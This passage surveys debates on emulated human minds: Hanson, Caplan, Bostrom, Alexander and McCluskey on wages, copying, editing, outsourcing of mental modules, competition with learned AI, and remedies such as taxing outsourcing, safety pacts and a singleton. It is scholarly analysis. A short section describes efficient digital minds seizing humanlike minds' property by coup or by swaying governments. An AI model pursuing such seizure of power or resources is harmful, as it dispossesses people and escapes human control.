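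A spur who believes that her other copies are also her may still fear death. Suppose she learns that a fire has destroyed all of those copies and every backup. If she is terrified, she fears death as most people do, and only that belief kept her calm before. If she is unconcerned and goes back to work, she lacks a fear that shapes how nearly all of us plan, remember and pay attention.

The length of the copy's life matters too. Many people would give up their memory of an afternoon in a good cause, but few would give up ten years in which they had married and made new friends. Competition would favour people who accepted larger losses whenever that saved money.

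In the 2010 passage, Hanson predicts that ems will at first accept death and long hours mostly through "strong delusory self-control", and only partly because their preferences have changed. An emulation who dreads deletion and talks herself out of the dread is recognisably human, though her life may be worse than Hanson's drunken party suggests. A colleague who had never felt the dread would behave the same way at work. But suppressing a fear probably takes some effort, so the fearless colleague would be slightly more productive and would be copied more often. Emulations can accept deletion and still think as we do, but selection would gradually favour those whose reasons for accepting it were least like ours.

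### Who would choose the brains

Caplan thinks real emulations wouldn't get to decide whether to make copies of themselves, as the lawyer in Hanson's example does. He argues that biological humans would at first control which brains they copied and the circumstances in which the copies woke. He doesn't expect the law to protect emulations either, because people feel little sympathy for anything that isn't human. Owners would pick docile people, run a few dozen copies under threat of death to find out what they could do, and then demand the same performance from every copy. Caplan concludes that a large majority of emulations would effectively be slaves with little human personality.

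Hanson gives several answers. *Caplan Debate Status* points out that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would either be volunteers who expected decent treatment or have been killed against their will. *The Future of Slavery* argues that close control through pain was useful for rowing galleys or picking cotton, but not for complex jobs that depend on workers' motivation and judgement. Hanson found no sign that employers or slave owners put much emphasis on docility. Docility goes with neuroticism, which is a trait of less productive workers. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, he adds that the most productive people he knows are "not remotely" robot-like. Owning a worker would also bring little profit where wages barely cover the cost of the hardware.

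Caplan's plan also has a practical difficulty, which his reader Peter McCluskey raised. If an em ran a thousand times faster than a person, nearly three years of its own time would pass between daily inspections by its owner. Em managers would run faster still, and McCluskey doubted that a firm under close human control could keep up with one whose managers had more freedom.

Hanson has the better evidence about productivity, but all of it comes from workers whom nobody could copy, test under threat and restore to an earlier state. He also concedes that if the law allowed slavery and someone enslaved even one productive em, copies of that em could fill a whole slave sector. In an exchange published by Caplan (2016), he says he carefully avoided claiming that ems would not be slaves.

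Emulations whose copies are profitable multiply, whether they are free workers who accept low pay or somebody's property. Owners might choose differently, though, preferring obedience to ambition, and could copy people who would never have agreed to be copied. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, notes his suggestion that digital minds might live much as slaves do without literally being slaves, and that competition might select those who liked living that way.

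### Whether the law would limit copying

Governments might forbid copying before any of this happened. In 1994 Hanson expected voters who already resented foreign competition for jobs to react far more strongly to "machine-people with strange values". He thought that without a world government or strong treaties, bans would only delay the change until some country allowed copying. Shulman adds that such a country might soon dominate the others. An economy that doubled every four weeks would double 13 times in a year and become about 8,000 times larger. Hanson also warns that weak or uneven limits on reproduction favour whoever is best at evading them.

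Much of this depends on how quickly an emulation economy could grow. Caplan calls monthly doubling Hanson's "single craziest claim". He expects zoning, other regulations and shortages of land and natural resources to slow growth, and would be amazed if emulations even doubled the world's present growth rate. Slower growth would probably mean slower copying. At one round of copying a year, the type in the worked example would need 284 years to become a majority, which would give governments far longer to notice and respond.

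### How much depends on Hanson's assumptions

Anders Sandberg, one of the two authors of the 2008 roadmap, thinks the book's method is unusual. In his *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he explains that futurists normally write several scenarios to cover a range of possibilities. Hanson writes one, choosing the likeliest option at each point or, when no option stands out, whichever is simplest to analyse. The risk is the *conjunction fallacy*, in which each added detail makes a story more convincing but less likely to be true. If a forecast contained ten independent details and each had an 80 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all ten were right would be

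0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11 per cent

Hanson puts the chance of his exact scenario at much less than one in a thousand. But he expects his analysis to be useful in at least 30 per cent of possible futures in which his key assumptions hold, and in at least 10 per cent of futures overall.

Sandberg proposes looking for the smallest changes to the assumptions that would radically alter the outcome. The predicted fall in wages holds under many changes. Wages would still fall if most emulations refused to copy themselves, because a few willing ones are enough. The fall also doesn't depend on the book's details about emulations living in dense cities or voting by speed. The prediction that the population would narrow to copies of a thousand people is less robust, because it would narrow less if employers placed a high value on variety.

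Hanson's most important assumption is that ems will arrive when other AI is less than halfway to human ability. Learned AI will probably reach human level before ems appear, but wages could fall in that case too. *Economic growth given machine intelligence* (Hanson, 2001) had already modelled the process for intelligent machines in general, and Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes a similar case today. Sandberg agrees that the economic argument seems fairly robust whether the new workers are emulations or other AI.

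Competition can select the most productive human minds only if there is paid work for them to do. If a learned system could draft contracts on a tenth of the hardware an emulation needs, the price of a contract would fall far below the cost of running Hanson's emulated lawyer, however hard she worked. Emulations might then exist mainly because people were willing to pay for their company or survival, and the people most copied would be those these patrons liked best.

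## How competition could change the emulated mind itself

Competition could change emulated minds through editing or outsourcing. This differs from filling the world with copies of a few hard-working people, which could leave each copy's mind as human as it was when scanned. *Editing* means altering an emulation so that it wants less sex, rest or distraction. *Outsourcing* means handing a mental function, such as arithmetic or planning, to a module or system outside the emulated mind. An edited emulation would still be one mind, though perhaps a strange one, but an emulation that kept outsourcing might eventually stop being a mind at all, even if all its former tasks still got done.

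### Bostrom's mindless outsourcers

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, tries to shake the belief that we can trust evolution to lead somewhere good. He describes two ways it might not, and offers them as possibilities rather than forecasts. He calls one of them "the mindless outsourcers", and it goes like this:

1. Some people upload and make many copies of themselves.
2. Researchers learn to isolate single modules of an uploaded mind and connect them to modules from other minds, perhaps after training them to communicate.
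3. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners, so they earn more. If several standards survive, some modules specialise in translating between them.
4. Emulations start buying in what they used to do themselves. They rent an arithmetic module for their accounts, then a language module to put their thoughts into words, and finally an executive module that reads their goals and manages their affairs.
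5. Emulations that keep these functions for themselves work less efficiently, and over time the others outcompete them.

Suppose this happens to Hanson's emulated contract lawyer. She loses nothing that matters when she stops adding up her own bills. But once a language module drafts her contracts and an executive module picks her clients, all that remains of her is a set of goals for the executive module to consult, which takes much less hardware than emulating her.

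Bostrom compares emulations that refuse to outsource with people who grow their own vegetables or knit their own cardigans. Such hobbies survive today because the hobbyists have income to spare. An emulation whose wages barely covered its hardware would have no money left for a hobby.

Unlike a biological person, an emulation has a financial reason to delete an ability it has outsourced. A woman who uses a calculator keeps the brain circuits that can add, because keeping them costs her almost nothing. An emulation has to rent hardware for all its circuits. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that the state of a human brain's synapses would fill three to five petabytes, and the operators would have to hold all of it in memory whether or not the emulation was using it. If the circuits for arithmetic took up 10 per cent of that memory and did nothing else, an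 owner who deleted them could run ten minds for the price of nine.

The modules that did the work in such an economy might have no value in themselves. Bostrom points out that we value corporations and states only for what they do for people, and that nobody thinks a neurosurgeon harms a piece of brain by removing it to help the rest. A society of modules and colonies of modules could be more intelligent and richer than ours with nobody in it to benefit. In his view, such a world would be worthless because none of the machines would be conscious; he doesn't object to machines replacing biological humans.

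### Whether a mind would come apart

Bostrom concedes that the most efficient grouping of abilities might be roughly human-sized. Perhaps a mathematics module has to fit a particular language module, and both have to fit a particular executive module, which might make common standards almost unworkable.

He sees no strong reason to expect this, because human minds may be the best arrangement only for things made of neurons. Engineers could copy an emulation's modules at will, send large amounts of data between parts of different brains, and build structures that neurons can't form. The best unit might then be a single module, a vast colony, or something as complex as a human mind but organised quite differently.

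Bostrom notes that economists have a large literature on a similar question, which goes back to Ronald Coase. Coase asked why firms employ people when they could buy each task on the market, and answered that using the market has costs of its own. Similarly, an emulation would gain from outsourcing a function if

*m* + *t* < *k*

where *m* is the price of the outside module, *t* is the cost of explaining the task and checking the result, and *k* is the cost of keeping the function in the mind. For a sum, *t* is close to nothing. For a decision about whom to marry, the module would need to know most of what the emulation knows and wants, so *t* might be larger than any saving. But copying reduces this cost too. An executive module that had learned one woman's goals could serve a million of her copies, and each copy would pay a millionth of the cost of teaching it.

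*k* is a saving only if engineers can remove a function without damaging the rest. Hanson gives a reason to doubt this in *How Does Brain Code Differ?* on Overcoming Bias, where he calls the brain's code a "big tangled package". A programmer can write a new function in a blank file, but evolution never separated software from hardware. Adding a function meant growing more brain, which takes up space and energy, so evolution kept reusing existing circuits. Hanson concludes that brains are better integrated than ordinary software but less modular, and that their parts are hard to use alone.

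*Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (Salatiello, 2026) presents modularity as one of the brain's basic principles, and as critical to how efficiently people learn and how well they generalise. This could be true even if the brain's parts are hard to outsource. Outsourcing requires that both the detached part and the rest of the mind keep working, and a module may not meet that requirement. A heart, for example, is a module of the body but is useless on its own.

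Evidence from ordinary brains is ambiguous. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* mentions that patients who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak. That might mean the lost tissue had a separate job, or that its job was spread so widely that other tissue could keep doing it. Hanson takes the second view and treats the brain's tolerance of damage as a sign of redundancy.

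Researchers could test this on an emulated mouse long before anyone emulated a person, by deleting the circuits for one ability, such as finding its way through a maze, and watching the mouse for months. If only that ability suffered, minds would look separable, as outsourcing requires. If the mouse also became worse at judging danger or raising pups, Hanson's tangled package would fit better. A stricter test would be to install the deleted circuits in an emulation of a different mouse. They would probably fail at first, since learning wires each mammal's cortex differently, but Bostrom allows that modules might need training before they could work together. Researchers would then have to find out whether the training ever saved more resources than it used.

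### One small piece at a time

In *Ems evolve*, a 2017 post on his blog Bayesian Investor, Peter McCluskey examines Bostrom's fears. He uses X to stand for whatever makes a mind worth caring about and considers two extreme cases.

In one scenario, a mind loses X in a single identifiable step. McCluskey suggests several reasons why people might take that step anyway. X might be unobservable, so nobody would ever know it had gone. People might care about it only in the abstract, like those who worried that cameras would steal their souls until they found a use for cameras. Or X might be real but hard to measure, like happiness, which he thinks farming may have reduced more or less permanently. He suspects that most worry about X is like the worry about cameras, because he hears many concerns about losing it but few proposals for protecting it.

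In the other case, X consists of many small features, and a mind can lose them one by one. McCluskey identifies this case with Bostrom's outsourcers and finds it harder to deal with, because the incentives favor giving features up. He already leaves navigation to his GPS, and he imagines leaving his blog to an AI next. His example is someone who gives up a millionth of the features she cares about to double her amount of the rest.

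We can work out where such bargains lead. Suppose she values her life at the number of features multiplied by the amount she has of each. If she has *m* features left, one more bargain multiplies the value by

2 × (*m* − 1) ÷ *m*

This is greater than 1 whenever *m* is greater than 2. Starting from a million features, she would accept 999,998 bargains in a row, each an improvement by her own standard, and stop with two features left. McCluskey finds it somewhat reassuring that the last steps resemble the single-step case, where selfish incentives no longer push people much further. In this example, though, that happens only after almost all the features are gone.

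The result depends on treating a mind as a list of separate features. Someone who thinks memories are worth little without the emotions attached to them would refuse much earlier. The bargains McCluskey imagines are also far more generous than most real ones would be. But emulations with no money to spare might accept much worse terms, and those who valued the features least would accept first.

He sees little urgency because he expects altering an existing emulation to bring only a small gain in efficiency, which would leave the fastest emulations plenty of time to react. But they would have to notice the altered type first, and a type with a 5 per cent advantage can remain rare for years before it takes over.

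### All work and no fun

In Bostrom's other scenario, "all-work-and-no-fun", the workers may remain whole and conscious, but they no longer do anything for its own sake. People enjoy humour, love, games, art, dancing, food and friendship partly because those tastes helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. Bostrom asks what grounds we have for thinking those tastes will keep doing so. The fittest worker might instead spend every waking moment improving "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

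He argues that our present tastes have survived because evolution hasn't had time to remove them. A man who wanted as many children as possible would donate sperm as often as he could, and very few men want to. Human generations are long, so a taste that no longer helps anyone reproduce can last for many centuries. Emulations could copy themselves in moments, so such tastes might disappear quickly among them.

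Some of these activities might survive as display. A peacock's tail shows that its owner is fit enough to carry it, and jokes, music and parties may likewise show off qualities that are hard to observe directly. Bostrom doubts that this would protect them, because much of nature's display serves to attract mates, and emulations can reproduce without mates. They could also hire auditors to inspect a mind and certify its abilities, much as lenders now check bank statements instead of judging customers by their appearance. And the displays that survived might not be worth keeping. The Kwakiutl of the American Northwest, for example, held ceremonies at which rival chiefs publicly destroyed their own wealth.

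Bostrom calls agents that keep consciousness and "hobbyist interests" *eudaemonic agents*, from the Greek word for a flourishing life. They could lose the competition by running out of resources and dying out, or by surviving without declining in number while their share of the world's wealth kept shrinking. Bostrom considers even the milder outcome a disaster, because their competitors would have used up matter and energy that could have supported better lives. He thinks only a world order able to coordinate everyone could reliably prevent it.

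Selection among people could slowly remove the sense of fun from emulations by favouring those who never had much of one. Editors might remove it faster and on purpose. Copying errors wouldn't remove it, because operators can check every copy against its original.

### Alexander on edited workers

Hanson's *The Age of Em* allows for small "tweaks" to minds that nobody yet understands well. Hanson suggests, for example, that many productive ems might accept a tweak with effects like those of castration, perhaps with a switch to reverse it. In his 2016 review of the book on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander argues that Hanson badly underestimates where such tweaks would lead.

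Alexander, a psychiatrist, starts from drugs that already exist. A high enough dose of the antidepressant Paxil can suppress sexual desire, so he expects employers to remove that desire from ems almost as soon as the first ones appear. Stimulants such as Adderall help people concentrate, but they can be addictive and harm the body. An em has no body to harm, its owner can restore it from a backup, and a simulated drug could act on one small region of the brain. He therefore expects employers to keep all their workers permanently on something better than Adderall, and to raise the dose if a worker drafting a contract starts to wonder about philosophy.

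He worries most about control of the brain's reward centres. An em that could switch on its own reward would no longer care whether it had leisure. He thinks that if its boss controlled the reward instead, the em's position would be worse than slavery. Researchers would also very quickly learn to make such changes, because they could test them on thousands of identical copies and restore any that died.

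Alexander places edited ems on a spectrum that ends in the Ascended Economy, an idea he takes from the writer Nick Land. He imagines a firm that makes batteries for electric cars and replaces its workers with robots, its inventor with a search algorithm and its chief executive with a program. Later it has no human shareholders or customers either, and it makes batteries for lorries that carry raw materials to other firms like itself. The economy keeps growing but serves nobody. He sees almost no interesting difference between this and a world of fully edited ems, whom he expects to be "effectively inhuman".

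Caplan also thought ems would differ only modestly from other AI, but for another reason. In his 2016 review for Econlib, he predicted that people would choose robot-like humans to emulate, so there would be less to edit.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson replied in Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em* that Alexander has too little respect for what human habits do. Evolution kept those habits because they once helped people compete, so designers would do better to repair and repurpose them than to discard them. Workers who take breaks get more done, apparently whether or not they are well motivated. When people's minds wander, they neglect the task at hand but search for hidden problems and opportunities. People who attend only to their immediate tasks often lose out to colleagues who build relationships, which love and sex help people form.

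According to figures from his book, which Alexander quotes, mental performance falls by about 0.1 per cent for each minute of work and recovers by about 1 per cent for each minute of rest. After an hour a worker is therefore about 6 per cent below her best and needs about six minutes to recover. Editing out her wish for a break wouldn't by itself stop her from getting tired.

But an employer could avoid the fatigue without editing anyone by using spurs, the short-lived copies that Hanson expects most ems to be. Spurs would fit his claim that human design would last, because they would be copies of whole people who had enjoyed breaks and friendships, but they wouldn't need either during the hour they existed. A reader of another of Hanson's posts raised a similar doubt about social life, remarking that cash machines don't keep up relationships with customers as bank clerks did. Hanson's defence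 therefore works best for long, open-ended jobs among colleagues.

How much editors could change an emulated mind would also depend on how well they understood the brain. Hanson argued in 1994 that people might add things on the outside but would stay much the same inside as long as this understanding was limited. He noted that evolution mostly leaves old brain systems alone and wraps new ones around them.

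Existing drugs suggest that crude interventions can already change basic mental functions. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* lists several examples: common antidepressants alter how people process emotion, tranquillisers such as Valium impair memory formation, and a change to a single amino acid in one enzyme measurably affects how people think. Small changes can thus alter a mind without anyone fully understanding why, though no employer would want some of the effects. With enough copies to experiment on, an editor could look for useful changes by trial and error.

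Editing ems would also be profitable. One of Hanson's readers imagined an edited em that did the same work with 10 per cent less processing power. If each copy paid its designers 5 per cent of its wages, the em could still take over an industry, and the designers would collect 5 per cent of that industry's wages until somebody found a better edit. Many people would then go into this kind of research.

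Part of the disagreement is about timing. Hanson defends his forecast for the early em era and says he isn't offering "any long term assurances". Alexander gives no timetable beyond his ten minutes. Both could be right if designers repaired human minds at first, then replaced most of what was there once they understood them better.

An experiment could test the two predictions against each other. Researchers would copy one scan many times, editing some copies so that they never rested or thought about anything but work, and leaving the rest unedited. Both groups would get the same six-month project, with vague goals and colleagues who had to be persuaded. At a thousand times human speed, this would take less than five hours. If the edited copies did better, the result would favour Alexander. If they excelled at hour-long tasks but missed problems that the unedited copies noticed, it would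 favour Hanson.

### The value of a life spent working

Even if Hanson and Alexander agreed about the results, they would disagree about whether they were bad. On Overcoming Bias, Hanson accuses Alexander of valuing people only for their leisure. He finds this ironic because Alexander works full time as a psychiatrist, also writes long essays, and is someone people in an em economy would want to copy almost exactly as he is. Hanson says most of the people we admire are workaholics, so he can't accept that similar ems would have worthless lives.

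Alexander admits that a utilitarian would struggle to object to people who were happy to work eighteen hours a day. He replies on Slate Star Codex that we have complicated values beyond comfort and security, and that he would defend his own even though he knows they are provincial and arbitrary.

Hanson's comparison with workaholics people admire is a good defence of the ems he expects, who still fall in love and get distracted, but not of the ems Alexander fears. A scientist who can't stop thinking about her problem has chosen it, can get bored with it and may drop it for a better one. She could do none of these things if somebody else controlled her reward centre, however absorbed she looked. Their dispute about values therefore matters most for cases in between, such as an em that freely chose to lose interest in everything except work it already loved.

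McCluskey would be fairly relaxed about such a case. He writes on Bayesian Investor that engineers could design minds to enjoy work without losing much of what he values, though he admits this relies on unproven assumptions. He suspects that people dislike work largely because they evolved to care about shorter periods than a modern career demands, and he would gladly alter his own mind to be more comfortable with long ones. He also thinks hard work could end once emulations had turned all the matter within reach into efficient computers and sent out probes to settle the rest of the universe. They would then have no good reason to keep working and could spend their resources on fun.

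That hope depends on emulations still wanting fun when the time came. McCluskey notes that a taste for fun would take very little storage compared with the rest of a mind, but even a tiny amount could matter after enough rounds of copying. Constant defence against hostile neighbours could also keep emulations working indefinitely.

### If emulations came first

In *Ems Give Longer Human Legacy*, Hanson argues that later software would inherit more from us if emulations came first. He reasons that emulations would be cheaper than biological workers, so designers choosing between human minds and software would use human minds for more tasks than they would without emulations, whatever the quality of the software.

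If software came first, engineers might invest so much in other designs before properly understanding the brain that switching would no longer be worthwhile.

An awkward consequence of Hanson's argument is that emulations could make human design last longer in software but bring whole human minds to an end sooner. He expects emulations to take brain models apart and reuse the pieces, which is also how the outsourcing Bostrom describes begins. A circuit from an emulated pilot might spend centuries steering cargo ships as one component of a much larger system. By Hanson's measure, that circuit would be part of our legacy, since later software would have inherited it from a human mind. But the society using it might be the kind Bostrom describes, with nobody left in it.

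Anyone who wants minds like their own to persist would care more about how long people kept running complete minds than about how much later software borrowed from the brain. In this respect, the advantage of emulations coming first depends on whether human abilities only work together. If they do, later systems with those abilities would have to include something like a whole person.

### Whether emulations would find work after learned AI

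Learned AI will probably already be at work in the economy when the first human emulation arrives. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that even superintelligent AI would need at least six months, and more realistically over a year, to produce one, because technicians have to prepare and image real tissue and test the method on animals.

At a workshop on brain emulation, Jacob Cannell said that emulated workers make economic sense only if an emulation, including the scan, costs no more in total than artificial general intelligence (Cannell 2023, *WBE*).

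In his 2026 essay *Lena, or the road not taken*, Belkin discusses a short story in which firms run millions of copies of one man's brain to write reports, translate and operate vehicles. He thinks real emulations will never face such competition, because there will probably never be economic demand for them. He observes that existing AI already equals or surpasses the story's copies at many of these tasks. Simulated brains would also, he argues, carry "legacy code" from a long struggle to survive, and nobody would design a mind that way to write software. He compares using them for such work to using human brains for long division. He takes some comfort in the lack of demand, because it means nobody would have a reason to enslave uploads either.

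Hanson sees the same inheritance as the result of an enormous search for useful designs. In Overcoming Bias' *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, he argues that emulations would find plenty to do even if software had already taken most jobs. Old technologies often survive beside new ones, as wood has beside steel and walking has beside cars. An old technology lasts when the new one's advantage varies a lot from use to use, and mental work is extremely varied. Biological brains are losing work to software largely because they can't move to better hardware. Emulation would remove this handicap, so he expects emulations to take back many of the tasks that people had lost.

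A simple model shows what his argument needs. Suppose that learned AI is on average *a* times cheaper than an emulation, and that the ratio varies between tasks along a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with one standard deviation equal to a factor of *s*. The share of tasks for which emulations would be cheaper is then

share = Φ(−ln *a* ÷ ln *s*)

where Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a value.

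| AI's average cost advantage (*a*) | Variation between tasks (*s*) | Share of tasks left to emulations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times | factor of 10 | 16% |
| 10 times | factor of 3 | 2% |
| 1,000 times | factor of 10 | 0.1% |

The numbers are invented, but they show that variety can save emulations only if AI's average advantage isn't too large. Hanson thought it wouldn't be, because he expected AI to improve through the slow accumulation of many separate tools. He thought it "pretty crazy" that one team might find a few insights and quickly build a system that can do nearly everything. Progress since then matches neither picture well. Belkin describes it as the use of old methods on a far larger scale, so it didn't depend on one team's insights. But it has automated translation, programming and report writing at about the same time, which would be surprising if each needed its own specialised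 tools.

The first emulations would be very expensive to run. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that one emulation running at normal human speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 chips like the H100, Nvidia's AI processor from 2022. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour, an emulation that needed 20,000 chips would cost $40,000 an hour. All the AI chips in the world at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 such emulations. These are one writer's rough estimates, made with the help of an AI, and better methods could greatly reduce the number of chips needed.

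One might expect cheaper computing to solve the problem eventually. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, gives reason to think it might not. He models an economy in which AI can do every kind of paid work if it has enough computing power. Wages don't fall to zero, because a worker still saves computing power that has other uses. But they can't rise above the cost of the computing needed to replace her. If computing costs *A* per unit and an AI needs α units for a piece of work, then

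wage ≤ *A* × α

Restrepo is writing about biological workers, who use no computing power themselves. An emulation does. If it needs *e* units for the same piece of work, it costs *A* × *e* to run, so it can earn its keep only if *A* × *e* ≤ *A* × α, or

*e* ≤ α

If chips became a thousand times cheaper, an emulation's costs would fall a thousandfold, but so would the most it could earn, because competing software would become cheaper too. A biological lawyer might therefore keep a job that her own emulation couldn't afford to take. These changes cancel out only if the emulation and its competitors use the same resources. An emulation is limited mainly by memory, so it would gain if memory prices fell faster than other computing prices.

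Biological workers can also accept pay cuts that would ruin an emulation. In a model from *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), when firms can copy AI workers of average human competence, wages fall by 30 per cent for human specialists and 46 per cent for human coordinators, but human employment doesn't fall. An emulation that already earned little more than its hardware cost couldn't cover that cost after a cut of that size.

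Hanson's prediction would still be plausible if researchers found important kinds of work for which learned AI needed more computing power than a faithful emulation would. If the computing power AI needed kept falling for every kind of work, including the vague and social kinds, Belkin would probably be right.

### Emulations without jobs

Besides labour, Cannell mentions personal survival as a motive for emulation, and competition from AI wouldn't remove that motive. People might pay to run emulations of their parents or themselves regardless of the market price of labour.

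An emulation living on savings or family support would be one of Bostrom's hobbyists. It would have no employer to edit it and no need to match anyone's output. If learned AI were better at the work, it could therefore protect emulated minds from the pressures that Bostrom and Alexander describe. But then the emulations wouldn't be running the world, so they wouldn't be humanity's successors.

Emulations would have some reason to delete parts of themselves. An emulation that wanted its savings to last could pay less rent for computing hardware by deleting circuits it rarely used, and engineers might already have deleted some before it was first run. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* lists pruning synapses among the most important ways to make emulations affordable.

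In Bostrom's scenario, emulations can't outsource mental work until researchers can isolate modules from brains and agree on standards for connecting them. Emulations that arrived after learned AI could skip this stage, because they could ask an AI system for what they wanted in ordinary language, as biological people do now. They could outsource arithmetic, translation and much of their writing on their first day, even if brains can't be separated into modules.

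In Overcoming Bias, Hanson predicts that brains will manage the big picture and artificial code the details, because code handles narrow, separate tasks best. Emulations would then keep the most important work. But he was thinking mainly of programs that people write in small, independent pieces. Training adjusts all of a learned system's connections together, which makes the system somewhat tangled, like a brain, so it may not be confined to the details. In the superintelligence case of *Organizing Intelligence*, human specialists are still worth employing in the large mixed firm, but human coordinators would be inefficient. If real firms turn out the same way, planning and management would be among the first tasks emulations hand over, although Hanson expected them to keep those longest.

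## Whether humanlike minds could be protected from competition

Emulations that kept whole human minds could lose to leaner rivals in either of two ways that Bostrom distinguishes. They could die out, or they could survive with an ever smaller share of the world's wealth. A measure that prevents one outcome may not prevent the other.

Humanlike emulations can avoid dying out if they have a secure income that covers their hardware, but to keep their share of the economy they need to grow as fast as everyone else. Bostrom would accept a smaller share if the economy grew enough, because he wants humanlike minds to have as many resources as possible. For example, a tenth of an economy of 5,000 units gives them 500, five times as much as the whole of an economy of 100. He suggests that property-owning robots without feelings could produce this growth.

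Bostrom argues that minds don't deserve to win just because they are fitter. He points out that a plague that killed every mammal would have proved fitter than the mammals, but that this wouldn't make the outcome good.

### Preventing rivals from arising

One option is to stop ruthlessly efficient minds from ever appearing, which would remove both dangers. At least one way they could arise, through random copying errors, is easy to prevent.

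Emulations would change by learning, enhancing themselves and combining modules from different minds, and nobody could predict all the results. To rule out every dangerous change, a government might have to ban enhancement, personal experiments and any reorganisation of society. Bostrom thinks such a static world would be undesirable in itself.

Prevention may also come too late. Some people alive today would upload if they could, copy themselves without limit and happily give up leisure to do it. Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to remove them from the population. A government could refuse to scan them, but it would have to identify them all beforehand. In the earlier example, a type that began as one emulation in a million became the majority in less than six years. Bostrom would therefore use prevention only as a supplement, such as a law against building powerful AI with goals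 hostile to human values.

### Taxing outsourcing

The other option is to change which minds succeed. Bostrom argues that a society's laws and institutions partly determine who is strong, so this would not mean propping up the weak. A ban on outsourcing would be crude, since outsourcing is often the most efficient way to get something done. He prefers taxing it and subsidising humanlike minds, so that emulations would outsource only where they gained most.

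A simple model shows how much such a tax could do. Suppose that in each round the wealth of whole minds multiplies by *g* and the wealth of outsourcers by *a* × *g*. The government then takes a fraction *t* of the outsourcers' wealth and gives it to the whole minds. The whole minds' share of all wealth settles where the transfer just makes up for their slower growth, which is at

share = *t* × *a* ÷ (*a* − 1)

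| Outsourcers' growth in each round | Whole minds' share with a 1% tax | Whole minds' share with a 2% tax |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.05 times that of whole minds | 21% | 42% |
| 1.5 times | 3% | 6% |
| 4 times | 1.3% | 2.7% |

Without the tax, humanlike minds' share would fall to zero in every row. Even a small tax can therefore keep them from dying out, but it preserves a large share only if their rivals' advantage is modest.

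The model assumes that officials can tell who is outsourcing. But emulations could outsource to very different degrees, from asking an AI system to translate a letter to letting an executive module run their lives. Designers would also have a reason to build minds with just enough human features to qualify for the subsidy.

### Why a free market might not be enough

People who value humanlike minds could pay for them, or spend their own time on friendship and music. Governments don't usually tax investment to encourage people to enjoy themselves now, so it isn't obvious that they would need to subsidise this kind of enjoyment. Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that the market alone would do enough.

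The first danger is theft. Efficient minds that became immensely powerful might seize the property of humanlike ones, either in a coup or gradually by persuading governments to pass unfair laws. Even if the courts protected existing property, the most efficient colonisers would probably be the first to reach the resources of space, which nobody yet owns.

The second reason is that humanlike minds may not stay humanlike. If some of them lose their taste for fun, or make copies that lack it, the humanlike population will shrink unless at least as many minds change in the other direction.

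Third, the survival of humanlike minds is a *public good*, meaning that people benefit from it whether or not they have paid for it. Suppose a conservation fund would cost $50 million, and a million people would each pay $100 to be certain of its success. The fund is worth $100 million to them, twice its cost. But each person knows that her own $100 will make almost no difference, so she spends it on something else, and the fund fails.

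### Safety pacts

Bostrom suggests *safety pacts* to reduce value drift. Before an emulation changes herself, she gives someone she trusts the power to undo the change if it turns out to be something she wouldn't have approved beforehand. The judge could be a copy of her earlier self, who would have a set period to reverse the change.

Suppose Hanson's emulated contract lawyer has engineers remove her tendency to daydream. A copy of her from before the edit spends time with the edited version, finds that she no longer cares about her friends, and restores the old settings. The earlier copy can catch this change because few people could judge better what the lawyer used to value.

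But the earlier self may decide too slowly. If the edited lawyer runs a thousand times faster and her earlier self takes a week to decide, the edited lawyer will live through 19 years before the decision. Undoing the change would then destroy her memories of those years, and she might well call that killing her. Running both at the same speed avoids the problem but doubles the hardware bill during the trial period, and a lawyer whose wages barely cover her own hardware can't afford that.

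The earlier self may be under the same pressure to compete. If the edited lawyer wins clients and the unedited one can't, rejecting the change could mean that neither can afford to keep running. A stored copy would be a safer judge because it doesn't have to earn a living. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* points out that people could use emulation to preserve entire minds and ask them about future choices, and that digital error correction would make corruption of these records extremely unlikely. But a stored copy would know nothing about what had happened since it was stored, so it would have to rely on whoever woke it, possibly the edited lawyer.

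It also matters which earlier self judges the changes. A long series of small changes will pass if each version needs approval only from the one just before it, but if the original judges every version, it may reject ordinary growth, much as a twelve-year-old might reject the interests he will have as an adult.

A safety pact can help emulations that want to stay as they are, but those that want to become pure workers won't sign one. Such pacts could therefore slow the loss of humanlike minds among their members, but would leave those members exposed to competition from rivals that haven't signed.

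### The argument for a singleton

Bostrom argues that only a *singleton*, a world order with a single independent decision-making power at the highest level, could keep a policy like the tax in force. A country could favour humanlike minds within its own borders, but it would still face competition from other countries.

In the first row of the table, a 1 per cent tax eventually makes the economy grow 1 per cent less in each round than an untaxed economy of outsourcers. If a rival country has no tax, the ratio of its economy to the taxing country's will double every 69 rounds. After 500 rounds, or less than ten years at one round a week, the ratio will have grown about 150-fold. Leaders who foresaw this might abandon the policy at once, before their country fell behind.

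A singleton has no outside competitors, so it can bear the loss. In Bostrom's usage, a singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance of leading powers, or even a widely shared moral code, provided it ensured its own enforcement.

War could also leave some humanlike minds protected from competition. Each side would probably include both humanlike and ruthless minds, but if advanced minds could bind themselves permanently to an alliance, the humanlike members of the winning side might be safe for good. Bostrom regards war as a destructive and risky way to get a result that people could reach by agreement.

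His argument is stronger when the goal is to preserve a large share for humanlike minds than when it is to prevent their extinction. A rich community of them that could defend itself cheaply might survive as long as it liked beside a rival 150 times its size.

### Hanson's advice

Hanson recommended in 1994 that people accept uploads. He argued that wages would fall but total wealth would rise, so almost everyone could gain. Someone who had invested in the firms that lent money to uploads could stop working and still get richer. He thought that if voters demanded action, politicians should at most tax uploads and copies and compensate the losers. He conceded that if each copy counted as a person, this would take money from the poor and give it to the relatively rich.

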